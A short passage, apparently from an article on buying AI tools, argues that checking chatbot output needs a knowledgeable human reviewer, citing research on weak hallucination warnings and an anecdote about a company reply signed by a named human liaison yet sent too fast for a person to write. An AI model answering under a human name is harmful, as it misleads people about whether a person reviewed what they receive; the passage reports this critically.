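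Somebody has to do that review, and a warning label is a poor substitute. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes research in which warnings about hallucination had weak and mixed effects. The buyer should ask who checks the output, whether that person knows the subject well enough to spot a mistake, and how much time they have for each answer. Miller, a business reporter in Australia, once sent questions to Aavegotchi, a cryptocurrency game company, and got a detailed reply in under ten seconds. It was signed "Alex Rivera", community liaison, but no person could have read the questions in that time, let alone checked the answers.
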